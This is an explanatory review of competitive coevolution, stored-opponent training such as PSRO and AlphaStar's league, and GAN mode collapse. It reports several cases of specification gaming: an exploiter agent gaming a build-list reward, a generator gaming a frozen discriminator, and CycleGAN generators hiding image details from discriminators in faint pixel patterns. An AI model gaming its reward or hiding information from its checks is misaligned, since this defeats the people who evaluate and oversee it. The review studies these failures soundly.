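The success of Archive* suggests that variety among stored opponents helps, though variety doesn't guarantee an arms race. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a method that deliberately collects many different kinds of strong opponent. In one run of a simulated battle, attacking the weakest archer spread from 0% to 40% of one side's stored strategies, while healing archers spread from 1% to 30% of the other's. Neither behaviour became common in the other two runs.

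To measure progress over time, Nolfi and Pagliuca divided the runs into ten phases and matched robots from each phase against opponents from all the others. All four algorithms made progress in the long term. With the three archive methods, the robots sometimes got worse from one phase to the next, though they improved more often. Only Generalist improved in every phase, on average across its ten runs.

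However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the held-back opponents, because Generalist also had 80 parents per species, while Archive had one. It didn't include a group with neither an archive nor a filter, so it can't measure how much the archives improved on ordinary coevolution.

### The earlier claim of long-term progress

Luca Simione and Stefano Nolfi included a control group in an earlier study, *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, which introduced the Generalist method and claimed the first long-term global progress in experiments of this kind. They ran each of three versions five times, for 150,000 generations per run. The full version trained robots against ten varied opponents from a set of 80 and used the rest for checking. A simplified version chose the ten opponents by average score alone. The control version trained every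 robot against all 80, leaving none for checking.

In the full version, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The simplified version also made progress, but its final robots were weaker. The control version showed no progress against past or future opponents, even though each of its robots trained against eight times as many opponents.

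This suggests a limit to another common remedy, scoring each strategy against every member of the opposing population. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) describes this method, which comes from military simulation. It prevents a strategy from winning by overfitting to a single rival, but a population can still overfit to all its current rivals together, which may have happened in the control runs.

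Simione and Nolfi also found slower progress than "long-term" might suggest. When tested against the final prey, predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the tests could easily have missed small gains. The prey kept improving for longer, until about generation 120,000.

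Simione and Nolfi wrote that the hall of fame guarantees historical but not global progress, but in the 2025 experiment it also produced global progress, though with more setbacks than Generalist. The new learning method may partly explain the difference, because it carries over some of the direction of earlier adjustments. Nolfi and Pagliuca say this can help robots stay effective against opponents from previous generations.

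### A strong predator that spins in place

Even the best robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth. That prey came from a different run, so the predator had never met it. Another predator kept repeating the same avoidable attack when a prey from an Archive* run circled it anticlockwise.

Here the predators' controllers responded badly to an unusual movement, and no prey exploited a fault in the simulator. A high average score concealed the controllers' weakness. If a designer expects an adversary to look for such movements, the worst result matters more than the average, but all four algorithms aimed to raise the average.

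### Stored opponents in reinforcement learning

Agents that learn by playing themselves can also go round in circles. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions. PSRO resembles the Nash memory, but it uses reinforcement learning to find new strategies:

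1. The program plays the stored policies against each other and records the average results in a table.
2. From the table it calculates a mixture of policies for each player.
3. It trains a new policy for each player to do as well as possible against the other's mixture.
4. It adds the new policies to the store and repeats the process.

The mixture determines how much past opponents affect training. If all the weight is on the latest opponent, training can cycle. Equal weight on every past policy works much like a hall of fame, while an equilibrium mixture can leave out policies that no longer matter.

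If the program finds exact best responses and uses equilibrium mixtures, it is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player game, but it may have to discover every strategy first, as it does in rock–paper–scissors. A policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may do badly against opponents the mixture leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy at least a small chance of selection.

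The table soon becomes large. With 100 policies per player, it has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. Researchers are still trying to make PSRO more efficient, by learning from less play in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and by avoiding game simulation in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of stored opponents is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it in a "league" of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

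A simplified test compared ways of choosing opponents. An agent that played only its current self reached an Elo rating of 1,519, but it won an average of only 46% of games against its most difficult past version. An agent that played past versions chosen uniformly won about 70% against its most difficult one, but its rating was only 1,143. The 376-point gap means the first agent should beat the second in about nine games out of ten. An agent trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents chosen by difficulty did well on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a 71% win rate against its most difficult past version. Much like Nolfi and Floreano's hall of fame, uniform sampling from the past reduced forgetting but produced weaker players.

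Part of the problem is that old opponents often have nothing left to teach. Vinyals and colleagues found that uniform sampling wasted many games on players the agent almost always beat. Their solution was to choose past opponent *B* with probability

$$\frac{(1 - x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - x_C)^p}$$

where *x<sub>B</sub>* is the agent's win rate against *B*, the sum covers all the available opponents, and *p* controls how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Suppose *p* is 1 and the agent beats three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. It then never plays the first, plays the second in one game out of six, and plays the third in the other five. The league keeps updating its estimates of these win rates, so an opponent can return if the agent starts losing to it again.

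The league also contained "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses. Main exploiters targeted the main agents, which DeepMind wanted to improve, and league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to a practice partner who exposes a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. The program periodically reset the exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so they could specialise without becoming good all-round players. In the simplified tests, main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

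The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and created almost 900 players. Its main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit them in repeated games.

### What the league missed

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues report that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive towers. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters became worse at finding weaknesses as the main agent improved. *TStarBot-X* (2020) had found a related problem in a smaller league, where the agent kept improving but the variety of strategies remained limited.

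Huang and colleagues therefore gave some exploiters specific strategies to pursue. One kind refined strategies that already worked well for the main agent, while another tried strategies that the main agent had rarely managed to carry out. At first, the second kind was prone to specification gaming. Its reward depended on how closely its list of buildings and units matched a target list, so it could score well by producing the common units and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues had to find this flaw and fix it themselves, by changing the rule so that an exploiter of this kind earned nothing more after its first mistake.

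The new system also predicted what its opponent was doing and earned rewards for useful scouting. It won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, who played it in series of 5 or 20 games, which gave them time to look for weaknesses. It used 64 graphics processors per agent, while AlphaStar used 256 processor cores of a different type, and it ran 2,400 games at once instead of 16,000.

Neither an archive nor a held-back group can test a candidate against a strategy that no stored or current opponent uses. Simione and Nolfi accept that success against a limited group doesn't guarantee global progress. They argue that the relatively few solutions that work against many opponents are likely to work against others too. That is plausible if the opponents are varied, but opponents from one run share a history and may all lack the same strategy. AlphaStar's developers tried to prevent this by starting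 from 971,000 recorded human games and rewarding agents for following human strategies, but people still beat it with a cannon rush.

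## Is mode collapse in generative adversarial networks the same failure?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also learns from an opponent that keeps changing, but it normally has one neural network on each side and no archive of past opponents. One of its most common failures is mode collapse, a lack of variety in its output. Some mode collapse is cycling like that seen in coevolved robots. But a GAN can also get stuck producing output with too little variety because its opponent is too weak to detect the problem.

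### How the two networks train each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, *G*, turns random numbers *z* into an example, such as an image. The discriminator, *D*, looks at an example *x* and outputs the probability that it is real. Both train on one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

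The first term is an average over real examples, and the second is an average over generated ones. The discriminator adjusts its parameters to raise the total, and the generator adjusts its own to lower it. In the 2014 experiments, the two networks took turns, one step each.

If *x* has probability *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) in the real data and *p<sub>g</sub>*(*x*) in the generator's output, the best possible discriminator is

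$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

When the generator matches the data exactly, this equals ½ everywhere and the total is −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only solution if the networks can represent any function. They also proved that training reaches it, but only for the case where each player can change its function directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the result does not apply to real training, which changes the networks' parameters instead.

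The total is a relative score, like a robot's success against its current opponents. It is also −1.39 when the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs ½, whatever the generator produces.

### From crowding to rotation

Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the discriminator is always the best possible one for the generator's latest output.

1. The generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. The discriminator rates cats at 0.36 and dogs at 0.83.
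2. Dogs now pass more easily, so the generator does best by making only dogs.
3. The discriminator adapts. It rates dogs at 0.33 and cats at 1.
4. The generator switches to making only cats, and the discriminator follows again.

If the generator happened to make equal numbers of each, the discriminator would rate both ½. The generator would then have no reason to keep or change that mixture, which is also a problem in rock–paper–scissors.

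Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator's best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only the example the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so every generator step is a partial collapse. When they trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, the generator moved from one cluster to another and never covered more than one well at a time.

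### The smallest model that rotates

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. In their "Dirac-GAN", every real example is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number *θ*. The discriminator gives a number *x* the score *ψx*, where a higher score means more likely to be fake. In the simplest version the payoff is *θψ*, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. If both take a step of size *h* at the same time, the new values are

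$$\theta' = \theta - h\psi \qquad \psi' = \psi + h\theta$$

Squaring and adding them gives

$$\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

The solution is *θ* = *ψ* = 0, and every step takes the players further from it. With *h* = 0.1, they circle it more than one and a half times in 100 steps, and their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.64.

Suppose they start at *θ* = 1 and *ψ* = 0. After 16 steps *θ* is about −0.03, so the generator is almost exactly right. But *ψ* has risen to 1.08, which pushes the generator past the target. By the time the discriminator's slope reverses, the generator is far away on the other side.

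Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. Mescheder and colleagues found that players who take turns circle at a roughly constant distance, and proved that they would stay on a circle even if their steps were infinitely small.

Their remedy is to charge the discriminator for having a steep slope. A penalty of *γψ*²/2 changes its step to

$$\psi' = \psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi)$$

With *γ* = 1 and the same start, the players' distance from the solution falls to less than 1% of its original value after 100 steps. Like reduced virulence, the penalty restrains the tester, but it doesn't move the solution, because the ideal discriminator already has zero slope there.

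For full-sized networks, the penalty applies to the discriminator's slope at real examples (R1) or generated ones (R2). Mescheder and colleagues proved that either version makes training converge if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data. On large image collections, GANs without a penalty quickly suffered mode collapse, while with R1 they trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

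### Is rotation the whole explanation?

The Dirac-GAN has only one kind of real example, so its generator can't produce some kinds and leave out others. The model explains why training may never settle, but not why a generator that has settled might still lack variety.

Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, suggested instead that mode collapse occurs when training reaches a bad local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change. That would make it more like a mediocre stable state than a cycle. At these equilibria, the discriminator often had steep slopes around some real examples, so they too added a slope penalty and reported fewer collapses.

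A slope penalty should help under either explanation, so the success of such penalties doesn't show which is right. But Mescheder and colleagues found that Kodali's version of the penalty doesn't make the Dirac-GAN converge. If Kodali's penalty does reduce collapse in real networks, it probably works by some means other than stopping rotation. Both mechanisms may well occur.

### How far the comparison with coevolution goes

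*Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers in evolutionary computation had identified most of these GAN training problems decades earlier. It matches mode collapse to focusing (the neglect of some abilities) and matches vanishing gradients to disengagement. Benford and Lehre also list GANs among the methods in which researchers have observed cycling or instability.

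The comparison is useful, but each pair differs in some way:

| In a GAN | In coevolution | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The generator rotates through kinds of example | Cycling | The designer knows what the players are circling: a match with the real data |
| A near-perfect discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient | Disengagement | A generator that always loses can still learn how to lose by less |
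| The generator makes only a few kinds of example | Overspecialisation | The designer can compare the output with real examples |

The second row depends on how a GAN learns. An evolved creature receives only a score, while a generator also receives a gradient that passes back through the discriminator and shows how to change each pixel to look more real. This feedback can fail when the discriminator becomes too good. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that, in the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

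Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy in 2014: have the generator maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead of minimising log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))). If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.1% chance of being real, and computes that probability from a raw score with the usual S-shaped function, the gradient with respect to the score has size 0.001 under the original rule and 0.999 under the new one. The same fake therefore gives the generator a much stronger training signal. A population of hosts that loses every game has nothing similar unless the contest records margins of defeat. However, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that, as the discriminator approaches perfection, the gradient vanishes under the original rule and becomes very unstable under the new one.

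A GAN has only one network on each side, but its generator still represents a mixture, much as a population does, because it produces a different example for each random input. All of its outputs depend on the same parameters, though, so a single update can shift the whole mixture towards one type, such as cats. A population usually takes several generations to lose a type, and some members may preserve it.

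### How many different images can a generator make?

The designer of a GAN has real examples, so it is easy to check for missing kinds when all the kinds can be listed, which is possible for handwritten digits but not for faces. In the digit test, researchers combine three digits into one image, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They use a separate network to count how many of these the generator produces.

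Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead used the birthday paradox. A group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. In the same way, duplicates in a small batch of images suggest that the generator has a limited stock. Their test has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
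3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.

If a batch of *s* images contains a duplicate about half the time, the generator probably makes no more than about *s*² different images. Two kinds of GAN trained on celebrity faces reached that rate with batches of about 400, which implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, compared with more than 200,000 images in the training set. A third kind needed a batch of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. Another GAN, trained on small photographs of objects, produced a duplicate within 50 images of cars, which suggests about 2,500 different cars.

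A generator could also fail this test by making one image very often and a huge number of others rarely, but its output would still lack variety. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

A rotating generator might produce many duplicates at any one moment, but Arora and Zhang's results also fit a lasting shortage of variety. Earlier theory had shown that a limited number of images, roughly proportional to the discriminator's size, can almost completely fool it. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and kept the other settings fixed, the estimated variety rose nearly in proportion, then levelled off. They describe the discriminator's weakness as a "loophole" in the training.

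This mode collapse is close to specification gaming. Every image may look real, but the designer wanted the full range of the data. The generator got a near-perfect score without producing that range because the discriminator couldn't distinguish its output from the data.

### When the discriminator stops moving

In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) tested whether trained GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three standard types of GAN, each on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score. In all six experiments its score improved rapidly, while its images completely lost their quality.

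A frozen discriminator is a fixed fitness function, and the generator gamed it. The same network had provided a useful training signal while it was still adapting. This is good evidence that the adaptation mattered, although it doesn't show how well a discriminator designed to stay fixed would have worked.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also proved that some GAN games have no equilibrium. To illustrate one of their cases with numbers, suppose the real data are centred on 0 with a variance of 4, but the generator's variance can't exceed 1. The generator's best match is then centred on 0 with a variance of 1. A discriminator can exploit the difference in spread by rating *x* as more real the larger *x*² is. The real data average 4 on this measure and the generator's output averages 1. If the generator moves its centre to 1, its average rises to 2, so it gains by moving away from the best match. The discriminator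 then learns to detect the new position, and the game continues.

An equilibrium does exist if the generator can reproduce the training examples exactly, but Farnia and Ozdaglar note that it would then be overfitting them. They argue that the definition of a solution should include the order of play. The designer wants the generator that does best after the discriminator has responded, which is the best worst case rather than a Nash equilibrium. They define a compromise, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust before the generator is scored but is penalized for large changes. The best generator in the Wasserstein GAN, the type they studied most closely, satisfies this definition.

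### Letting the generator look ahead

Metz and colleagues used a similar idea in training. Before each generator update, their program calculates how the discriminator would change over its next few steps and uses that response in the update. They call this unrolling. The generator gains less from moving towards making only dogs, because the calculation includes the discriminator's reaction.

On the eight clusters, a generator with ten unrolling steps soon covered all of them and stayed there. On the 1,000 combinations of digits, the average number that the generator produced depended on unrolling and on the size of the discriminator:

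| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Doubling the discriminator's relative size helped more than ten steps of unrolling, which fits Arora and Zhang's result. Metz and colleagues also found that reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so they had to use small networks to see the effect.

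On small colour photographs, unrolling made no obvious difference to how the images looked. But when Metz and colleagues searched each generator for its closest match to particular training images, the version with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of them and the standard version for less than 1%. Looking at a few samples is therefore a poor way to detect mode collapse. Unrolling also makes each training step take longer, in proportion to the number of steps it looks ahead.

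### Populations of generators and discriminators

Al-Dujaili and colleagues applied coevolution to mode collapse. Their system, Lipizzaner, arranges GANs on a grid, with one generator and one discriminator in each cell. Networks compete against those in neighbouring cells, and the better ones spread. Gradient steps replace random mutation. At the end, it outputs a mixture of the generators from one neighbourhood, so the result doesn't depend on a single network.

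In one comparison on celebrity faces, an ordinary GAN collapsed and had not recovered ten generations later. The same type of GAN trained with Lipizzaner on a grid of only four cells recovered in the next generation, because a neighbouring cell's network replaced the collapsed one.

In *Lipizzaner*, Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018) tested larger grids on handwritten digits. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. To give single GANs a fair share of computing time, they trained 2,880 of them. The best scored 22.5, but even the worst result from an 8 × 8 grid was better, at 21.5. On celebrity faces, grids of 4 and 16 cells were not significantly better than a single GAN, with ten runs of each.

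Competition may not fully explain the impressive digit result. A mixture of several generators can cover more kinds of digit than one generator can, even if they never compete. Lipizzaner also adjusts the proportions of the mixture to improve a fixed outside score such as FID, and this contributes to the result.

*GANGs* (2017) and *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) adapt the Parallel Nash Memory and its equilibrium mixtures to GANs. They treat every possible setting of a network's parameters as one strategy in a finite game. The game has an enormous number of strategies, so the method is practical only if it can find a good mixture of a few networks.

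### A better loss for a single pair

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) returns to one network per side and changes what the discriminator compares. The paper explains mode collapse this way: an ordinary discriminator draws one boundary between real and fake, so the generator can succeed by moving all its fakes to the same place just past that boundary. The paper therefore uses an earlier "relativistic" loss, which scores each fake against a real example. A fake that looks convincing next to a cat may not look convincing next to a dog, so the generator can no longer succeed by putting all its fakes in one place.

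They combined this loss with both slope penalties and tested it on the 1,000 combinations of digits, using a small network:

| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training failed | 693 combinations |
| Relativistic | Training failed | 1,000 combinations |

This result helps separate the two mechanisms. The penalties made training stable, but training with the ordinary loss still missed 307 combinations, so stopping the instability did not by itself restore variety. The failures with R1 also show the limits of the earlier proof, which guarantees convergence only near a solution, while training starts far from one.

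R3GAN, which adds a modern network design, again produced all 1,000 combinations, while StyleGAN2, a widely used older GAN, produced 940. On photographs, R3GAN's output was more varied than that of earlier GANs. It was about as varied as, or slightly less varied than, the output of diffusion models, which build images by removing noise in many steps. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large images from ImageNet or on generating images from text.

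GANs are still faster than diffusion models, since they make an image in one pass, whereas diffusion models usually need tens or hundreds. They are also useful when there is little data. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to create synthetic images of embryos. But the theory remains incomplete. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual ways of training GANs as practical methods, "not exact saddle solvers", meaning they don't guarantee an equilibrium.

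### A message hidden from the discriminators

Adversarial training can also allow cooperation. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matching pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps, and another does the reverse. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. The generators also share a reconstruction loss, which is low if a photograph turned into a map and back closely matches the original. The designers hoped this would force the map to show what was in the photograph.

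Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed aerial photographs contained details missing from the maps they were generated from. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed that area as plain grey. The first generator had encoded the details as faint variations between pixels, and the second had learned to decode them.

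Several tests confirmed this. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues could also make the second generator produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. The signal needed became weaker as training continued, which they took as a sign that the second generator was cooperating by becoming more sensitive.

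Chu and colleagues say that the model learned to "cheat", and this is specification gaming in the strict sense. The reconstruction loss was supposed to measure whether the map preserved the photograph's content in a meaningful way, but the generators achieved a low loss with maps that did not. There were few other ways to achieve a low loss, because one map can correspond to many photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree.

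The discriminators didn't prevent the trick because they were trained only to tell real images from generated ones, and the signal was faint enough for the maps to remain realistic. Stronger discriminators might have detected it, but the generators would still have needed somewhere to store the missing details. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to each map for the extra information, so that the generators wouldn't need to hide it.

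## When coevolution and a fixed fitness function were compared, which did better?

Coevolution did better in most of the direct comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On one task it succeeded in 86 of 100 runs, while evolution with a fixed way of choosing tests succeeded in two. But the advantage depended on details such as whether the populations were arranged on a grid. On the same task, coevolution without a grid or any other help did worse than ordinary evolution.

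A fair comparison needs a separate measure, because a coevolved candidate's score depends on its opponents, and a candidate selected on fixed tests may have adapted to those tests. The experiments below evaluated both kinds of candidate in the same way, usually on something neither had been selected for.

### Sorting sixteen numbers

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, looked for short sorting networks for 16 numbers. The best design of 1962 needed 65 comparisons, and its inventors conjectured that no network could do better. Others reached 63 in 1964, then 62 and finally 60 in 1969.

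Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each network bred with others nearby. With fixed scoring, a network's score was the share of randomly chosen lists it sorted correctly. In the coevolving version, sets of 10 to 20 lists evolved on the same grid, and each set earned a point for every list the network at its location failed to sort. The best network needed 65 comparisons with fixed scoring and 61 with evolving lists. Neither version directly rewarded networks for using fewer comparisons, so the number of comparisons is a reasonable independent measure of which did better.

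The difference is larger than it looks, because Hillis started every network with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best designs. If the winning networks kept them, evolution added 33 comparisons without coevolution and 29 with it, while the 60-comparison design needs 28.

Hillis gave two reasons for the improvement. After a few generations, almost every network could sort most of the random lists, so testing on them was largely a waste of time. Evolving lists stayed informative, and a few per network were enough. When a flawed design became common, the lists also evolved to expose its flaws, which stopped it from taking over.

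The experiment has several weaknesses as a comparison:

- Hillis reported the best network from each method but not how many runs it took to find them.
- The runs with fixed scoring lasted up to 5,000 generations, and some with evolving lists lasted tens of thousands. Extra time might not have helped the fixed version, though, since it tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations.
- Hillis also tried changing the lists over time, or from place to place, without evolving them, but described only the evolving lists in detail because they gave the most interesting results. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from changing the lists at all.

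The benefit is not automatic either, since under ordinary scoring Cartlidge's evolving lists did not clearly beat random ones in small populations.

### Finding the majority

Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, ran a much better controlled experiment. They used the cellular automaton task described earlier, in which a rule has to turn every cell in a row to whichever state was more common at the start. The row had 149 cells, and each cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side.

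Both versions had 900 rules on a 30 × 30 grid and ran for 5,000 generations. Each rule's score came from nine starting rows, one at its own location and eight next to it, so both versions used about 40 million tests per run. They differed only in where the rows came from. In the fixed version, the program made new random rows every generation, with every proportion of ones equally likely. In the coevolutionary version, the rows evolved to defeat the rules.

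Pagie and Mitchell then judged the rules on a separate set of rows, in which each cell was equally likely to be a zero or a one. These rows are hard because most of them are close to an even split. Evolution on this task usually finds three kinds of rule, one after another:

1. Default rules always give the same answer, so they are right about half the time.
2. Block-expanding rules give one answer unless they find a long block of the opposite state, which they spread across the whole row. They are right 55% to 72% of the time.
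3. Particle rules send signals along the row that interact to settle the answer. They are right at least 72% of the time.

Particle rules appeared in 86 of the 100 coevolutionary runs and in 2 of the 100 runs with a fixed fitness function. All the other runs stopped at block-expanding rules.

Block expansion is a shortcut that scored well on the fixed version's rows. Suppose a rule answers "mostly ones" whenever it finds seven ones together. A random row with 80% ones almost always contains such a block, and a row with 20% ones almost never does. But if the row is almost evenly split, the block appears a little under half the time, whichever state has the majority. By a rough calculation, this rule would be right on about 90% of the fixed version's rows but on little more than 60% of the rows used for judging.

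The shortcut stopped working when the rows evolved too. While block-expanding rules were common, many rows evolved what Pagie and Mitchell call deceptive blocks, such as a long block of ones in a row that was mostly zeros. Rules that relied on blocks got these rows wrong, so selection favoured rules that didn't rely on them.

To check this explanation, Pagie and Mitchell ran a third version in which only the number of ones in a row could evolve. The program shuffled the cells every generation, so no deceptive pattern could survive. Particle rules appeared in 23 of 100 runs. The patterns therefore account for most, but not all, of coevolution's advantage. The rows still became more evenly split as the rules improved, which probably helped too.

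However, the third version produced better particle rules: the best in each successful run averaged 80% correct, compared with 76% when whole rows evolved. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rules evolved against whole rows had adapted to the unusual patterns in those rows and become less general. Evolving the tests made a run far more likely to find a good kind of rule, but the rule it found was slightly less accurate.

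The comparison was not entirely fair. The scoring method described earlier favoured the easiest coevolving rows that still defeated a rule, which kept the tests informative. The fixed version had no similar mechanism, and about nine in ten of its rows had fewer than 45% or more than 55% ones. A schedule of random rows whose share of ones gradually moved towards 50% would have been a stronger baseline.

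### The same task without a grid

Both main versions used a grid, so the grid alone can't explain why one did so much better. But coevolution may need the grid. Pagie and Mitchell cite earlier work in which the same kind of coevolution cycled when the program kept moving individuals to random places. Rows with mostly ones gave way to rows with mostly zeros, and the rules switched between always answering "ones" and always answering "zeros". Without this mixing, different rules and rows survived in different parts of the grid, and good rules evolved.

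Jan Paredis had encountered the same problem without a grid in *Coevolving Cellular Automata* (1997). According to Pagie and Mitchell, Paredis avoided it by replacing the evolving rows with random ones, which is effectively a return to a fixed fitness function. In *Coevolutionary Learning* (1998), Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack reported a very significant improvement on the best known results. They attributed the success to coevolution, though they had also used fitness sharing, which gives a rule more credit for a row that few other rules get right.

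Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000), in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, tested that explanation by adding one component at a time. They used Juillé and Pollack's settings, with 200 rules and 50 runs per method. The table shows the share of runs that produced a rule correct on at least 70% of the hard rows, and the share that reached at least 80%.

| Method | At least 70% correct | At least 80% correct |
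|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 29% | 6% |
| Random rows with fitness sharing | 43% | 10% |
| Evolving rows with fitness sharing | 47% | 27% |

For results on coevolution alone, Werfel and colleagues relied on Paredis's experiments instead of running their own. Those experiments used a somewhat different version of coevolution and never produced a rule that was 70% correct. On that evidence, evolution alone did better than coevolution alone.

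They concluded that fitness sharing was the key technique. The 70% column supports this, since adding coevolution changed the success rate by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance with 50 runs. The 80% column supports it less well, because there coevolution nearly tripled the success rate and fitness sharing alone added little. A designer could leave out coevolution if a decent rule is enough, but probably shouldn't if the goal is the best possible rule.

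Coevolution also seemed to help the population stay varied. Each rule is a string of 128 bits. In a typical run with neither coevolution nor fitness sharing, the average difference between two rules fell from about 18 bits to 12 over nearly 800 generations. With fitness sharing alone it stayed around 17.5, and with both it rose from about 15 to 21.

### Five ways to test a formula

Nathan Williams, a student of Mitchell's, tried to find out which part of spatial coevolution was responsible for its success. Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, used a problem in which a program has to find a formula that matches this function:

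$$f(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+x^{-4}} + \frac{1}{1+y^{-4}}$$

The candidates were formulas built from *x*, *y*, random constants and the four arithmetic operations, and the tests were 676 evenly spaced points. A run succeeded if it produced a formula that was within 0.01 of the right value at every point and that survived for 50 generations. All five versions kept 2,500 formulas on a grid for up to 500 generations. They differed in how they scored each formula:

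| Points used to score a formula | Number of points | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving points nearby | 9 | 39 |
| All evolving points on the grid | 2,500 | 26 |
| Random points | 9 | 7 |
| Every possible point, with fitness sharing | 676 | 6 |
| Every possible point | 676 | 0 |

The last version used a fixed fitness function with complete information. It selected formulas on the same points that later decided success, which should have been an advantage, and it used 75 times as many tests per formula as the winning version. Yet it never succeeded, perhaps partly because it rewarded a low average error, while success required a small error everywhere. But average error also improved only in small steps, never in the sudden large ones that led to exact solutions in other versions. Williams found that the fittest formulas quickly took over the population, which left little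 variety.

The other rows indicate that the points had to evolve towards the formulas' weaknesses. Testing on only nine points was not enough, since random points led to success in seven runs and evolving points in 39. Variety was not enough either, since fitness sharing kept the population varied but succeeded in only six runs.

Testing formulas on nearby points also helped. When every formula was tested on all the evolving points, 26 runs succeeded instead of 39. In an example run of this version, groups of points repeatedly spread from the centre towards the edges, which Williams interpreted as a response to formulas that had lost the ability to handle those areas. This comparison separates the effect of local testing from that of coevolution, but it can't show what the grid itself contributed, because formulas in all five versions still competed and bred with their neighbours.

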